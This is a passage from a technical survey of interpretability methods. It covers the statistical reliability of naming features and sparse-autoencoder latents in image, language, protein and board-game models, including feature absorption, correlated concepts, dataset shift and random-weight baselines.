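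The margin assumption is also hard to satisfy. For accuracy, with 10,000 samples and 1,197 concepts, p falls to 0.05 only if Δ is at least 0.046. Real margins can be much smaller, as in La Rosa and Gilpin's compositional search, where quite different formulas had nearly the same IoU. A researcher also cannot check the margin directly, because it depends on the true scores.

The sets are still useful as a measure of how much a name depends on the particular samples. Yan and colleagues applied the procedure to Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect on three image classifiers. The table gives the average share of runs won by the most frequent name, and the average number of names needed to cover 90 percent of runs:

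| Network | Network Dissection: top name | Network Dissection: names needed | CLIP-Dissect: top name | CLIP-Dissect: names needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 | 53.7% | 5.61 |

On ConvNeXt, the name from a single run of Network Dissection would probably change with another sample of similar images. Neither Network Dissection nor CLIP-Dissect is always the more stable method. On ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect tended to produce abstract names such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", while Network Dissection named concrete things.

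A name that stays the same across resamples can still be wrong, because systematic label errors and a score's bias toward broad concepts affect every run. The check takes little extra computing time, since the network has to process each image only once. For CLIP-Dissect, 100 runs added about 30 percent to the computing time.

### Patches from the same image

The bound assumes independent samples. This is reasonable if each sample is a separate image, but many of the methods described earlier score patches, pixels or tokens. Patches of one photo share its lighting, scene and objects, and tokens of one text share its subject and style. If a detector wrongly fires on one patch of a brick wall, it will probably fire on the neighboring patches too.

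Zhang and Amini (2022), in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, survey results for samples like these. One of them, due to Svante Janson, extends Hoeffding's inequality to sums of dependent variables. Suppose the images are independent, but the m patches within each image may depend on each other in any way. The patches can then be divided into m groups, each with one patch from every image, so that the patches within a group are independent. For n patches in total, the probability that the measured accuracy is off by r or more becomes at most

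$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2nr^2}{m}\right)$$

The effective sample size is the number of images, n/m. For a layer with a 7 × 7 grid, 10,000 patches come from only about 204 images, and the accuracy error for 1,197 concepts rises from 0.023 to 0.16.

This is again the worst case. If each image supplies m patches and the errors on any two of them have a correlation of τ, the variance of the measured accuracy grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)τ. With 49 patches per image and a correlation of only 0.1, this factor is 5.8, so 10,000 patches are worth about 1,700 independent ones.

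Concepts labelled for whole images are affected most. A scene with 38 images has 1,862 positive patches on a 7 × 7 grid, but they show only 38 places.

Researchers should treat the image as the unit of sampling. All patches of an image should go into the same split. Otherwise, the held-out score will partly reflect how well the name fits near copies of the patches used to choose it. Researchers should also draw whole images in the bootstrap and report how many images, as well as how many patches, contain a concept. Duplicate photos, which CelebA contains, should stay together too. For text, the unit of sampling is the document.

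Keeping related examples in the same split sometimes has little effect on accuracy. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) trained probes to predict how a language model would respond to a disturbance in its written reasoning, for example whether it would correct an error or carry it forward. Keeping all continuations of one question in the same split changed accuracy by less than two percentage points. This is good evidence that the probes had not merely learned to recognize questions, and the check required no new data.

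### A different probe dataset

More samples make a name more certain only for the kind of data they come from. A million more Pascal images would show more precisely which concept fits best on Pascal, but a different concept could still fit best on ADE20k. Resampling can't detect such a difference because every resample comes from the same collection.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found many such disagreements, and few came from units that respond to both concepts. Of the 69 mismatched units counted in their appendix, only 7 passed the 0.04 cut-off for both names.

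Reference directions from probes also vary between collections. The researchers trained probes for 32 concepts on each of the two collections. The probes detected their concepts well, with a mean AUC above 0.85, but the two probes for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078. For "rock", it was −0.024. The collections contained different distractors, which could explain the difference. An unnamed direction could therefore match the "rock" probe from one collection but not the one from the other.

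The collections differ in how common each concept is and in what their images show. Pascal's bedroom images tend to be close views of a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show whole rooms. To estimate how well each collection represents the network's training data, Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained the classifier's last layer to copy its original predictions, using images from one collection at a time. The copy's predictions matched the original's on 75.7 percent of images for ADE20k and 63.7 percent for Pascal. They recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the training data, which makes ADE20k the better choice here, though not a particularly good one.

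Text has the same problem. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the ten sentences with the largest projections onto each neuron or random direction in each of four text collections. Neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs in one collection, historical events in another, and people taking out objects in a third. They found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. Sets of ten sentences showed a pattern 82 percent of the time for random directions, 80 percent for neurons, and 14 percent when the sentences were chosen at random.

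This is partly because each collection occupies its own region of BERT's representation space, so the sentences farthest along a direction come from a different region in each collection. The researchers also checked the whole range of projections by testing whether a word became steadily more or less common along a neuron's direction. This happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9 percent in all four.

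Searching for the best latent for a concept has the same problem. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched about 131,000 latents of a sparse autoencoder for ones that detect whether the language model Gemma 2 has been asked an answerable question. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and the best latents in one layer reached an accuracy of about 0.8. Applying the union bound to the latents instead of the concepts gives an error in measured accuracy of at most about 0.06, so luck in the search cannot explain this result.

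Yet the same latents transferred unevenly. Several did well on equations with known or unknown variables but badly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The performance of a linear probe trained on SQuAD also varied a lot, and it did badly on questions about celebrities. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also tested detectors on changed data, including translated texts and altered names, and found that single latents often did worse than ordinary probes.

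In an earlier layer of Gemma 2, Heindrich and colleagues found latents that worked well on BoolQ, the equations or the celebrity questions, but the search on SQuAD had not selected them. A researcher who used only SQuAD would have missed these latents, no matter how many examples they used.

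## Labels for features of language, protein and board-game models

The naming procedure works on tokens just as it does on image patches, but nobody has to outline cars by hand to get the labels. A program can replay a chess game to find where the pieces stand, look up a protein in a database, or check the first letter of a word. Four studies that used such labels also chose different thresholds and scores:

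| Input | Directions | Source of labels | Threshold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Othello moves | 4,096 or 8,192 latents | rules of the game | best of ten | F1 |
| Proteins | 10,240 latents or 320 neurons per layer | expert-reviewed database | best of five for each latent and concept | F1 with adjusted recall |
| Proteins with repeated segments | about 3,400 neurons per model | fixed rules and a repeat-finding program | none | signed AUC |
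| Single words | about 16,000 or 65,000 latents | spelling | any activation above zero | F1 |

### Board games

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studies two small language models, one trained on chess games and one on games of Othello. The models receive only the moves, written as text, but linear probes can read the position of the pieces from their activations. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on these activations and tested the latents against facts about the board. The chess facts include 768 about the position of pieces, such as "there is a white knight on f3" (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares), and strategic ones such as "there is a fork". The rules of the game determine every label, so none are wrong or missing.

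A latent fires when its activation exceeds a fraction t of its maximum. The researchers tried ten values of t, from 0 to 0.9, and the best was usually 0.2 or lower. Their coverage measure searches by concept:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \max_{i,\,t}\; F1(i, t;\, c)$$

Here i runs over the latents. Coverage is 1 if every fact on the list has a latent that detects it perfectly.

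Board reconstruction lets several latents share the work. On 1,000 games, the researchers gave each latent every label for which its precision was at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predicted a piece on a square whenever any latent with that label fired, and computed the F1 of the predicted board. These are the best results for piece positions:

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
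|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Latents, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many latents respond to a combination of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. Suppose ten latents each fire on a different tenth of the positions with a pawn on e4, and on no other positions. Each has an F1 of only 0.18 for that pawn, but together they reconstruct it perfectly. Naming each of them "pawn on e4" would hide what distinguishes them.

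The model with random weights is an essential comparison for the strategic facts:

| Fact about the player to move | Probe F1 | Best latent F1 | Best latent F1, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

The score of 0.96 for "has a queen" is weak evidence of anything the model learned, because players usually have a queen early in the game, so a latent that tracks the move number can score well. The 0.38 for "has a fork" is better evidence. If a player could give check in 35 percent of positions, a detector that always fires would score 0.52 on "can give check".

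Such shortcuts can occur even when the labels are exact. Pieces on their starting squares are easy to predict from how far the game has gone, so Karvonen and colleagues left them out. With those pieces included, latents from the model's first layer, where probes find little information about the board, reached a reconstruction score of 0.52 instead of 0.01. The perfect score for "is in check" may also come from a shortcut, since chess notation marks a check with a plus sign.

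Exact labels can also fit two names equally well. The latents usually track "my knight" rather than "the white knight", but the researchers used only positions with White to move. In those positions both names have the same labels, so both get the same scores.

### Protein annotations

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, named latents for ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences, in which each token is one amino acid. They drew the names from 433 concepts in Swiss-Prot, an expert-reviewed protein database. They rescaled each latent to a maximum of 1, tried thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and kept the one with the highest F1 for each pair of latent and concept. The same latent can therefore have different thresholds for different names, so each name needs to be given with its threshold.

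Many Swiss-Prot labels cover a domain, a region that can be hundreds of amino acids long, while a latent may respond to only a few positions in it. One latent fires on two positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain (part of an enzyme that cuts and rejoins DNA) and nowhere else. Its precision is 1, but its recall is 0.011, which gives an F1 of 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore count recall by domain:

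$$\text{adjusted recall} = \frac{\text{domains with at least one true positive}}{\text{all domains}}$$

Precision still counts single amino acids. The recombinase latent now has a recall of 1 and an F1 of 1.

The adjustment is reasonable for this latent, but it makes high recall easy to reach for long domains. A latent that fired on a random 1 percent of amino acids would hit 95 percent of domains that are 300 amino acids long. With a recall of 1, F1 exceeds 0.5 when precision exceeds one third, so a latent can get a name even if nearly two thirds of its firings lie outside the concept. For a rare domain, a precision of one third is still far above chance.

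Simon and Zou counted a latent if its F1 for some concept exceeded 0.5 on both the validation set and the test set, each containing 25,000 proteins. In the best layers, 2,548 latents and 46 neurons passed. Much of this gap arises because there were 32 times as many latents as neurons; 25 percent of the latents passed, compared with 14 percent of the neurons. The latents matched 143 different concepts and the neurons matched 15, which is stronger evidence in favor of the latents.

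The names can still be too narrow. Three latents were named after the same family of beta barrels, which are barrel-shaped protein structures. The latent with an F1 of 0.998 was specific to that family, but the other two, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611, also responded to other beta barrels.

As a control, the researchers shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model. No latents passed the test for any Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds matched a single type of amino acid. A latent for glycine is therefore weak evidence of what the network learned in training, because the input already identifies each amino acid.

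Some apparent errors were due to missing labels in the database. For example, one latent fires on a short pattern called the Nudix box. It fired strongly on a protein without that label in Swiss-Prot, but another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif for the protein. An apparent false positive can therefore reveal a missing label, but Simon and Zou had to check other sources to find out.

### Signed scores and a randomized control

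Simon and Zou's thresholds detect only high activations. This suits latents, which cannot go below zero, but a neuron may respond to a concept with strongly negative values. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) used a signed AUC to include such neurons. They studied how two protein models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, fill in a hidden amino acid when the segment around it occurs twice in the protein, possibly with differences. They found the neurons that matter most for this task, 3,394 in ESM-3 and 3,510 in ESM-C, then named each one after the best-scoring of about 160 concepts.

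The list includes the 20 amino acids, groups with similar chemistry, and "inside a repeated segment". Another 110 groups come from BLOSUM62, a table of how readily one amino acid replaces another during evolution.

A neuron's score is the ordinary AUC if its activations on a concept's tokens are mostly positive, and 1 − AUC if they are mostly negative. A mostly negative neuron with an AUC of 0.02 therefore scores 0.98. This rule is stricter than taking the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC. A neuron with an activation of −0.1 on the concept and −2 everywhere else has an AUC of 1 but scores 0, because its activation on the concept is negative but higher than elsewhere.

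A single name can still leave out half of what a neuron does. For example, one neuron in ESM-3 responds positively to phenylalanine and negatively to tyrosine, a similar amino acid, but the procedure names the neuron after only the better match.

Pomerants and colleagues required an AUC of at least 0.99 for two kinds of concept: special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a sequence, and the amino acid in the other copy that lines up with the hidden one. The high cut-off makes sense because each protein contains only one such amino acid. In a protein of 300 tokens, an AUC of 0.9 would mean that about 30 other tokens had higher activations than that amino acid, while 0.99 would mean that about three did. One ESM-3 neuron reached 0.993 for the amino acid that the model needs to copy.

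The researchers left out tokens with doubtful labels, including repeats that their selection rules had excluded and two positions on either side of each repeat's boundary. They left out the positions near boundaries because neurons often fire there. This avoids penalizing a neuron for an imprecise boundary, but it also removes some of the neuron's false positives.

As a control, they replaced each concept's tokens with a random set of the same size and again took each neuron's best score. They report that almost all neurons scored far higher with the real concepts.

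This control rules out luck in choosing the best of many scores, but it is easy to beat. The data cover about 3,000 proteins, so even a concept that occurs once per protein has about 3,000 positives. The best of 160 random scores should then be only about 0.51, by the formula given earlier for AUC's standard deviation.

A harder control would use random groups of amino acids, to show how much better the BLOSUM62 groups fit than arbitrary ones. Pomerants and colleagues suggest that the similarities the models learn match the substitution tables biologists use, since many neurons got the name of a BLOSUM62 group. But a neuron that responds only to isoleucine would score about 0.67 on a group of isoleucine and two unrelated amino acids, if all three are equally common.

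A neuron's name also doesn't show how it affects the output. Many of the neurons named after repeated segments made the correct amino acid less likely, even though the task depends on recognizing the repeat.

### "Starts with S", except "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested latents on the first letters of words. They used autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and chose the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the probe.

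In one autoencoder, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on the word "short", although a probe classified that word correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to "short" in its various spellings, fired instead.

Latent 1085 also supplied the information about the first letter. Its direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it was about five times as active as latent 6510. Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other latent did. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the part of latent 1085's direction that lies along the probe.

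Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It happens because training rewards an autoencoder for using few latents. Let u and v be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short", so the activation vector for "short" is u + v. Two separate latents would each need an activation of 1, and the penalty is proportional to their sum, 2. A single latent along (u + v)/√2 reconstructs the vector just as well with an activation of √2, about 1.41. The "S" latent then has to stay off for "short", or the reconstruction would contain u twice.

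The researchers reproduced the effect in artificial data. A general feature was present in 25 percent of samples and a specific one in 5 percent, always together with the general one. The autoencoder learned a latent that fired when the general feature was present without the specific one. As a detector of the general feature, this latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 20/25, so its F1 is 0.89, although it misses every sample with the specific feature.

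A good overall score can hide such a gap because recall counts the misses without showing what they have in common. If 1,000 words start with S and a latent misses only "short", its F1 is 0.9995. That miss would be harmless for most purposes, but Chanin and colleagues are concerned about latents meant to track concepts such as deception, where one consistent exception could matter a lot.

### Counting the absorbed words

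To measure absorption, the researchers looked for words that the probe gets right and the latent misses:

1. Find the main latent for a letter, or several if the letter has separate ones, for example for capitals.
2. Collect the words on which none of these latents fires but the probe is correct.
3. For each word, measure how much setting each active latent to zero reduces the model's preference for the correct letter.
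4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words the probe gets right.

Every autoencoder tested showed absorption, and larger and sparser ones showed more. The true rate is probably higher, because the measure leaves out cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorption. The measure also stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has copied the letter information to another token.

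*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, extended the measure to partial and shared absorption. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that this version measures how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction instead of setting latents to zero. It therefore works in every layer but no longer checks whether the model uses the contribution.

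### What the labels can establish

Absorption was easy to identify here because "short" clearly starts with S and the probe shows that the activations contain this information, so the failure must be in the latent. The chess labels would allow the same test. Some of the low coverage in chess may be absorption, with a latent for one piece switching off when a latent for a whole configuration fires.

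If a latent doesn't fire on one protein family that Swiss-Prot labels with its concept, another latent might fire on that family instead, or the annotation might be wrong. Adjusted recall also can't reveal a gap inside a domain, because it counts the whole domain as found if the latent fires anywhere in it.

A high score can be less informative when the labels follow a simple rule. A word's first letter or an amino acid's chemical group depends only on the token itself, so a direction can score well just by recognizing tokens. A chess piece's position, by contrast, depends on the whole game. Once the researchers had excluded the starting squares, almost none of the position could be reconstructed from a model with random weights, so a high reconstruction score was good evidence that the trained model had computed it. In the repeat study, the amino-acid labels are exact, but a program produces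 the repeat labels, so an apparent false positive for a repeat may be a real repeat that the program missed.

### Preventing absorption

Making an autoencoder less sparse reduces absorption but does not eliminate it, and Chanin and colleagues found that less sparse autoencoders tend to have less precise first-letter latents. The Matryoshka autoencoder is a more promising remedy. It reconstructs the activations several times, first with only a small group of latents and then with larger groups that include the earlier ones. If the small group has no latent for "short", the "S" latent has to fire on that word to help reconstruct its activations. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a standard autoencoder showed absorption on artificial data with general and specific features, and the Matryoshka version avoided it.

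In the *SAEBench* comparison of seven designs, Matryoshka autoencoders had the least absorption, though some others reconstructed activations better. As the number of latents increased from about 4,000 to 65,000, absorption got worse in all the other designs but only slightly worse in the Matryoshka ones.

*Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a different problem with small groups of latents. An autoencoder with too few latents mixes related features into one latent. One test used a single latent and two features, a general one and a specific one that accompanied it a fifth of the time. The latent's cosine with the specific feature was about a quarter of its cosine with the general one. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help. A Matryoshka autoencoder may also have this problem, because it trains its first latents as a small autoencoder.

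*HiPACE* (2026) calculates when a loss of detail becomes worthwhile for the autoencoder. It uses "absorption" for a somewhat different case, in which the dictionary keeps the direction that a family of concepts shares, such as "fruit", at the expense of separate ones for apples and pears. Suppose k members of the family are active at once, each with a distinctive part of length α, and each active latent costs λ. Separate latents cost kλ. A single shared latent costs λ and leaves an error of kα². The shared latent is therefore cheaper when

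$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With three active members and α = 0.5, this happens once λ exceeds 0.375.

Other designs build the hierarchy into the autoencoder. *Tree SAE* (2026) aims to learn general and specific features together with the links between them. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) also describes an encoder that chooses latents one after another. On artificial data, this encoder recovered hierarchical structure that ordinary autoencoders missed.

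## Correlated concepts and single-attribute changes

Even with exact labels, a direction can get the name of a concept that merely tends to accompany the one it detects. Suppose that, out of 10,000 images, 1,000 contain a sink, 1,000 contain a mirror, and 800 of these contain both. A detector that fires exactly on the sinks has an IoU of 1 for "sink". For "mirror" it has

$$IoU = \frac{800}{1{,}000 + 1{,}000 - 800} = 0.67$$

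The IoU of 0.67 for "mirror" is higher than the 0.57 for "car" in the first worked example, where "car" was the best name available. If "sink" is not on the concept list, the detector will probably be named "mirror". The same happens if more than a third of the sink labels are missing at random, because the IoU for "sink" then drops below 0.67. Testing on a held-out split would not reveal the error, since sinks and mirrors occur together there too.

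The two scores also say little about how a detector combines the concepts:

| Detector fires on images with | Fires on the 200 with only a sink | Fires on the 200 with only a mirror | IoU for "sink" | IoU for "mirror" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a sink | yes | no | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| a mirror | no | yes | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| a sink and a mirror | no | no | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| a sink or a mirror | yes | yes | 0.83 | 0.83 |

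All four detectors fire on the 800 images with both objects and on none of the 8,800 with neither, so they can differ only on the remaining 400 images.

### Scoring on images with one concept and not the other

The simplest remedy is to report how often the detector fires on sink-only and mirror-only images. A sink detector fires on 100 percent of the sink-only images and 0 percent of the mirror-only images, and a mirror detector does the reverse. To avoid depending on a threshold, a researcher can compute an AUC with the sink-only images as positives and the mirror-only images as negatives. An AUC above 0.5 favors the name "sink". With 200 images of each kind, an AUC above 0.56 would be significant at the 0.05 level. If the two objects shared 980 of their 1,000 images, only 20 of each kind would remain, and the AUC would have to exceed 0.68 to be significant.

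Label errors matter more in these small groups. If a tenth of the mirror labels are missing at random, 80 of the 280 images labelled "sink only" also contain a mirror. But 400 or so images are few enough to check by hand. The two groups may also differ in other ways, which is a harder problem. Sinks without mirrors are often in kitchens, so a kitchen detector could be mistaken for a sink detector.

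A researcher can apply the same idea to a single name by using matched negatives. Eighty percent of the images with a sink also contain a mirror, so they choose negatives with the same share of mirrors, for example 200 images with a mirror but no sink and 50 with neither. A mirror detector then fires on 80 percent of both the positives and the negatives. Its balanced accuracy for "sink" falls from 0.89 to 0.50, while a true sink detector still scores 1.

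The sibling images that Hoang and colleagues generate as negatives control for a correlated concept only if that concept also appears with the siblings. For example, if mirrors appeared about as often in pictures of bathtubs as in pictures of sinks, using the bathtub pictures as negatives would expose a supposed sink detector that actually detects mirrors.

Another way to choose between rival names is to generate images of each and measure how many activate the neuron strongly. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, the images that most activated one ResNet-18 neuron suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", which dogs often have together. Of the images generated for "small round beards", 26 percent activated the neuron strongly, compared with 98 percent for "curly dense coat". Across a layer of ResNet-50, adding this check raised the average share of strongly activating images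 from 73 to 86 percent. Part of the rise is automatic, because the method discards names with below-average shares and then averages the rest.

### Fitting all concepts together

Scoring each concept separately gives "mirror" credit for every sink that has a mirror near it. The method in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* instead predicts a neuron's activation from all the concepts at once:

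$$a(x) \approx \sum_{c} w_c\, P(c \mid x)$$

Here P(c | x) is the probability that image x contains concept c, taken from labels or estimated by SigLIP. A concept gets a large weight only if it helps predict the activation when the other concepts are already in the sum. For the sink detector, the best weights are 1 for "sink" and 0 for "mirror".

Naming a direction works less well when the labels are incomplete. If 40 percent of the sink labels are missing at random, IoU and correlation both rank "mirror" first. A joint least-squares fit gives "sink" a weight of 0.58 and "mirror" 0.51, so the correct name still ranks first, but the weight on "mirror" is much too large. If "sink" isn't on the list of candidate concepts, "mirror" gets a weight of 0.78.

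When there are thousands of concepts, the method first fits all the weights with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. It then builds a short explanation one concept at a time. At each step, it tries the ten unused concepts with the highest weights and keeps the one that predicts best together with those already chosen. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if another one would add too little.

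The researchers scored explanations on held-out images in two ways. One is the correlation between predicted and real activations. The other replaces the real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much this disturbs the network's output. A score of 0 means the disturbance is as large as when the neuron always outputs its average, and 1 means there is none. These are the averages for a late layer of ResNet-50:

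| Method | Correlation | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Joint fit, dataset labels | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Joint fit, SigLIP estimates | 0.38 | 0.073 |

Much of the gain probably comes from using several names and the neuron's whole range of activations. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs, and the methods that give a single name missed the dogs. The test doesn't show that joint fitting picks the right concept when two occur together, because sinks and mirrors, for example, would still occur together in the held-out images, and an explanation with the wrong one would predict almost as well. Even the best replacement score is very low, which the researchers attribute largely to neurons having no simple explanation.

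### Entangled concept vectors

Correlated concepts also affect the probes that serve as named references. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call a concept vector entangled with a second concept if samples containing that second concept also have higher projections onto it. They studied this with generated images of simple shapes, training one network on each of three versions of the data:

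- In the first version, every combination of color, shape and texture was equally likely, and the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity.
- In the second, triangles were the only red shapes, though they also came in other colors. The two vectors had a small positive cosine similarity.
- In the third, red and triangles occurred only together. The two vectors were almost as similar to each other as different vectors for the same concept.

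Even the small similarity in the second version produced a misleading result. The researchers tested which concepts raised the network's score for "striped triangles", a class that has nothing to do with color. They found that "red" was important, along with "striped" and "triangle". Yet the network recognized all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it is unlikely to have relied on red.

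The choice of negatives can entangle vectors too. In a network that detects melanoma, probes for clinical concepts reached only 50 to 65 percent accuracy with random images as negatives. With images labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 percent. But the vector for "regular vascular structures" was now most similar to the one for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures". Nicolson and colleagues suspect that because both probes had the same negatives, each may have learned to detect vascular structures of any kind. They conclude that neither set of vectors is fit for interpreting the network, even though the second set was more accurate.

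One proposed remedy is to train the vectors together and push them apart. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, start from patterns, the estimates of writing directions described earlier, and minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\, \lVert CC^\top - I \rVert_F^2$$

The first term keeps each vector representing its own concept. In the second term, the rows of C are the concept vectors, scaled to length 1, and I is the identity matrix. This term is zero when all the vectors are perpendicular to one another, and α sets its weight.

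For the 40 attributes in CelebA, the vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular with little loss of AUC on average. "Pale skin" gained the most AUC and "young" lost the most. A very large α made the AUC collapse. Adding the original "necktie" vector to an image generator's internal representation produced mustaches and glasses along with the tie. Adding the perpendicular vector produced the tie with fewer side effects.

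Erogullari and colleagues got better evidence from a controlled test, because they created the correlation themselves. They printed a timestamp on 40 percent of the photos of blond people and 0.5 percent of the others, so that a classifier would learn to rely on it. They also added a white box to half of the photos with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Removing the original timestamp direction made the classifier slightly more accurate on photos with timestamps but much less accurate on clean ones. When they removed the perpendicular direction instead, the classifier did well on both.

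However, perpendicular vectors are not always correct. If a network represents two concepts along directions 60 degrees apart, making the vectors perpendicular turns them a total of 30 degrees away from the true directions. The AUC may not reveal this error because it is computed on photos in which the concepts are still correlated.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried a more targeted correction with the probes they had trained on false positives. They subtracted from each ordinary probe its component along the corresponding false-positive probe. For most concepts, images optimized to activate the corrected probe showed the concept more clearly, but these images are the only evidence for the correction.

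None of these methods can separate two concepts that always occur together, as in the third set of shapes. That requires new images.

### Matching latents to annotated concepts

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test with new images, reported in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained sparse autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 latents on the image vectors of CLIP and of DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. They used bird photos from CUB, which has 312 attributes, and everyday scenes from COCO, which has 80 kinds of object. A latent fires on an image when its activation is above zero.

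They search by concept, choosing for each attribute the latent with the highest F1. A single latent may cover only part of an attribute, so they also developed a greedy method that combines several:

1. Start with all the images that have the attribute.
2. Choose the latent that best matches the images still on the list, and remove those on which it fires.
3. Repeat, up to three latents in the main experiments. Stop earlier if adding a latent no longer raises the F1 of the whole set, which fires whenever any of its latents does.

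To choose latents in step 2, Klotz and colleagues recommend a version of F1 that gives precision more weight:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\, P R}{0.25\, P + R}$$

where P is precision and R is recall. Later latents can make up for low recall, but they can't undo false positives. Suppose an attribute has 100 positives. Latent X fires on 90 of them and on 90 negatives. Latents Y and Z split the same 90 positives between them, with 50 for Y and 40 for Z, and each fires on 10 different negatives. F1 prefers X to Y, by 0.64 to 0.63, and then stops because neither Y nor Z adds anything. F0.5 prefers Y, by 0.74 to 0.55, and then adds Z. Together Y and Z reach an F1 of 0.86.

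The paper's formula for the final score joins the latents with AND, but its algorithm and its later test both use OR. AND would make no sense here because Y and Z never fire on the same image.

The greedy sets scored higher than single latents for every type of autoencoder. Taking the latents with the highest individual scores works badly because they add false positives and detect little that the others miss. For one autoencoder with 256 latents, trained on the scenes, sets of the ten highest-scoring latents scored 0.08 above an untrained autoencoder, while the greedy sets scored 0.34 above it.

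But the greedy method can also add latents that detect correlated concepts, because even a loosely related addition can raise the score, as it can with names that join several concepts with OR. Suppose one latent fires on half of the 1,000 images with sinks and on nothing else, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Adding a latent that detects mirrors perfectly brings in 400 more images with sinks and 200 without, which raises F1 to 0.86, so the set named "sink" would include a mirror detector.

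### Untrained baselines

By chance alone, the best of 4,096 latents will match an attribute better than the best of 128. In an untrained autoencoder with random weights, the matching score rose steadily with the number of latents, for both networks and both datasets. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained autoencoder's score, computed with the same matching method, from the trained one's. Without this correction, a larger dictionary could look more interpretable even if its latents had learned nothing.

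They also used untrained autoencoders and random activations to check the measures themselves. These are the results for CLIP:

| Measure | What it compares | Untrained autoencoder, relative to trained ones |
|---|---|---|
| Matching score | firings and annotations | clearly lower |
| Edit score (explained below) | firings before and after a change to the image | close to zero |
| Monosemanticity score (MS) | images that activate the same latent | about the same |
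| Feature monosemanticity score (FMS) | latents and attributes, using a trained predictor | about the same for birds, lower for scenes |
| CKNNA | which images are close neighbors before and after encoding | higher |

CKNNA is probably higher for the untrained autoencoder because random projections tend to preserve distances between points. Preserving these distances doesn't show that any single latent has a meaning.

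An untrained autoencoder still receives activations from a trained network, so this baseline tests only what training the autoencoder adds. To test whether the network's own training matters, researchers train an autoencoder on a network with random weights, as in the chess and protein studies. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that latents from random language models can get similar scores for automatic descriptions to those from trained ones. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues found that such scores were only slightly higher for the trained model. The random model even scored higher on a test of whether changing a few latents affects one concept without affecting others. But probes on the raw activations were 94 percent accurate for the trained model and 84 percent for the random one. The 84 percent shows how much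 a probe can detect from the input alone.

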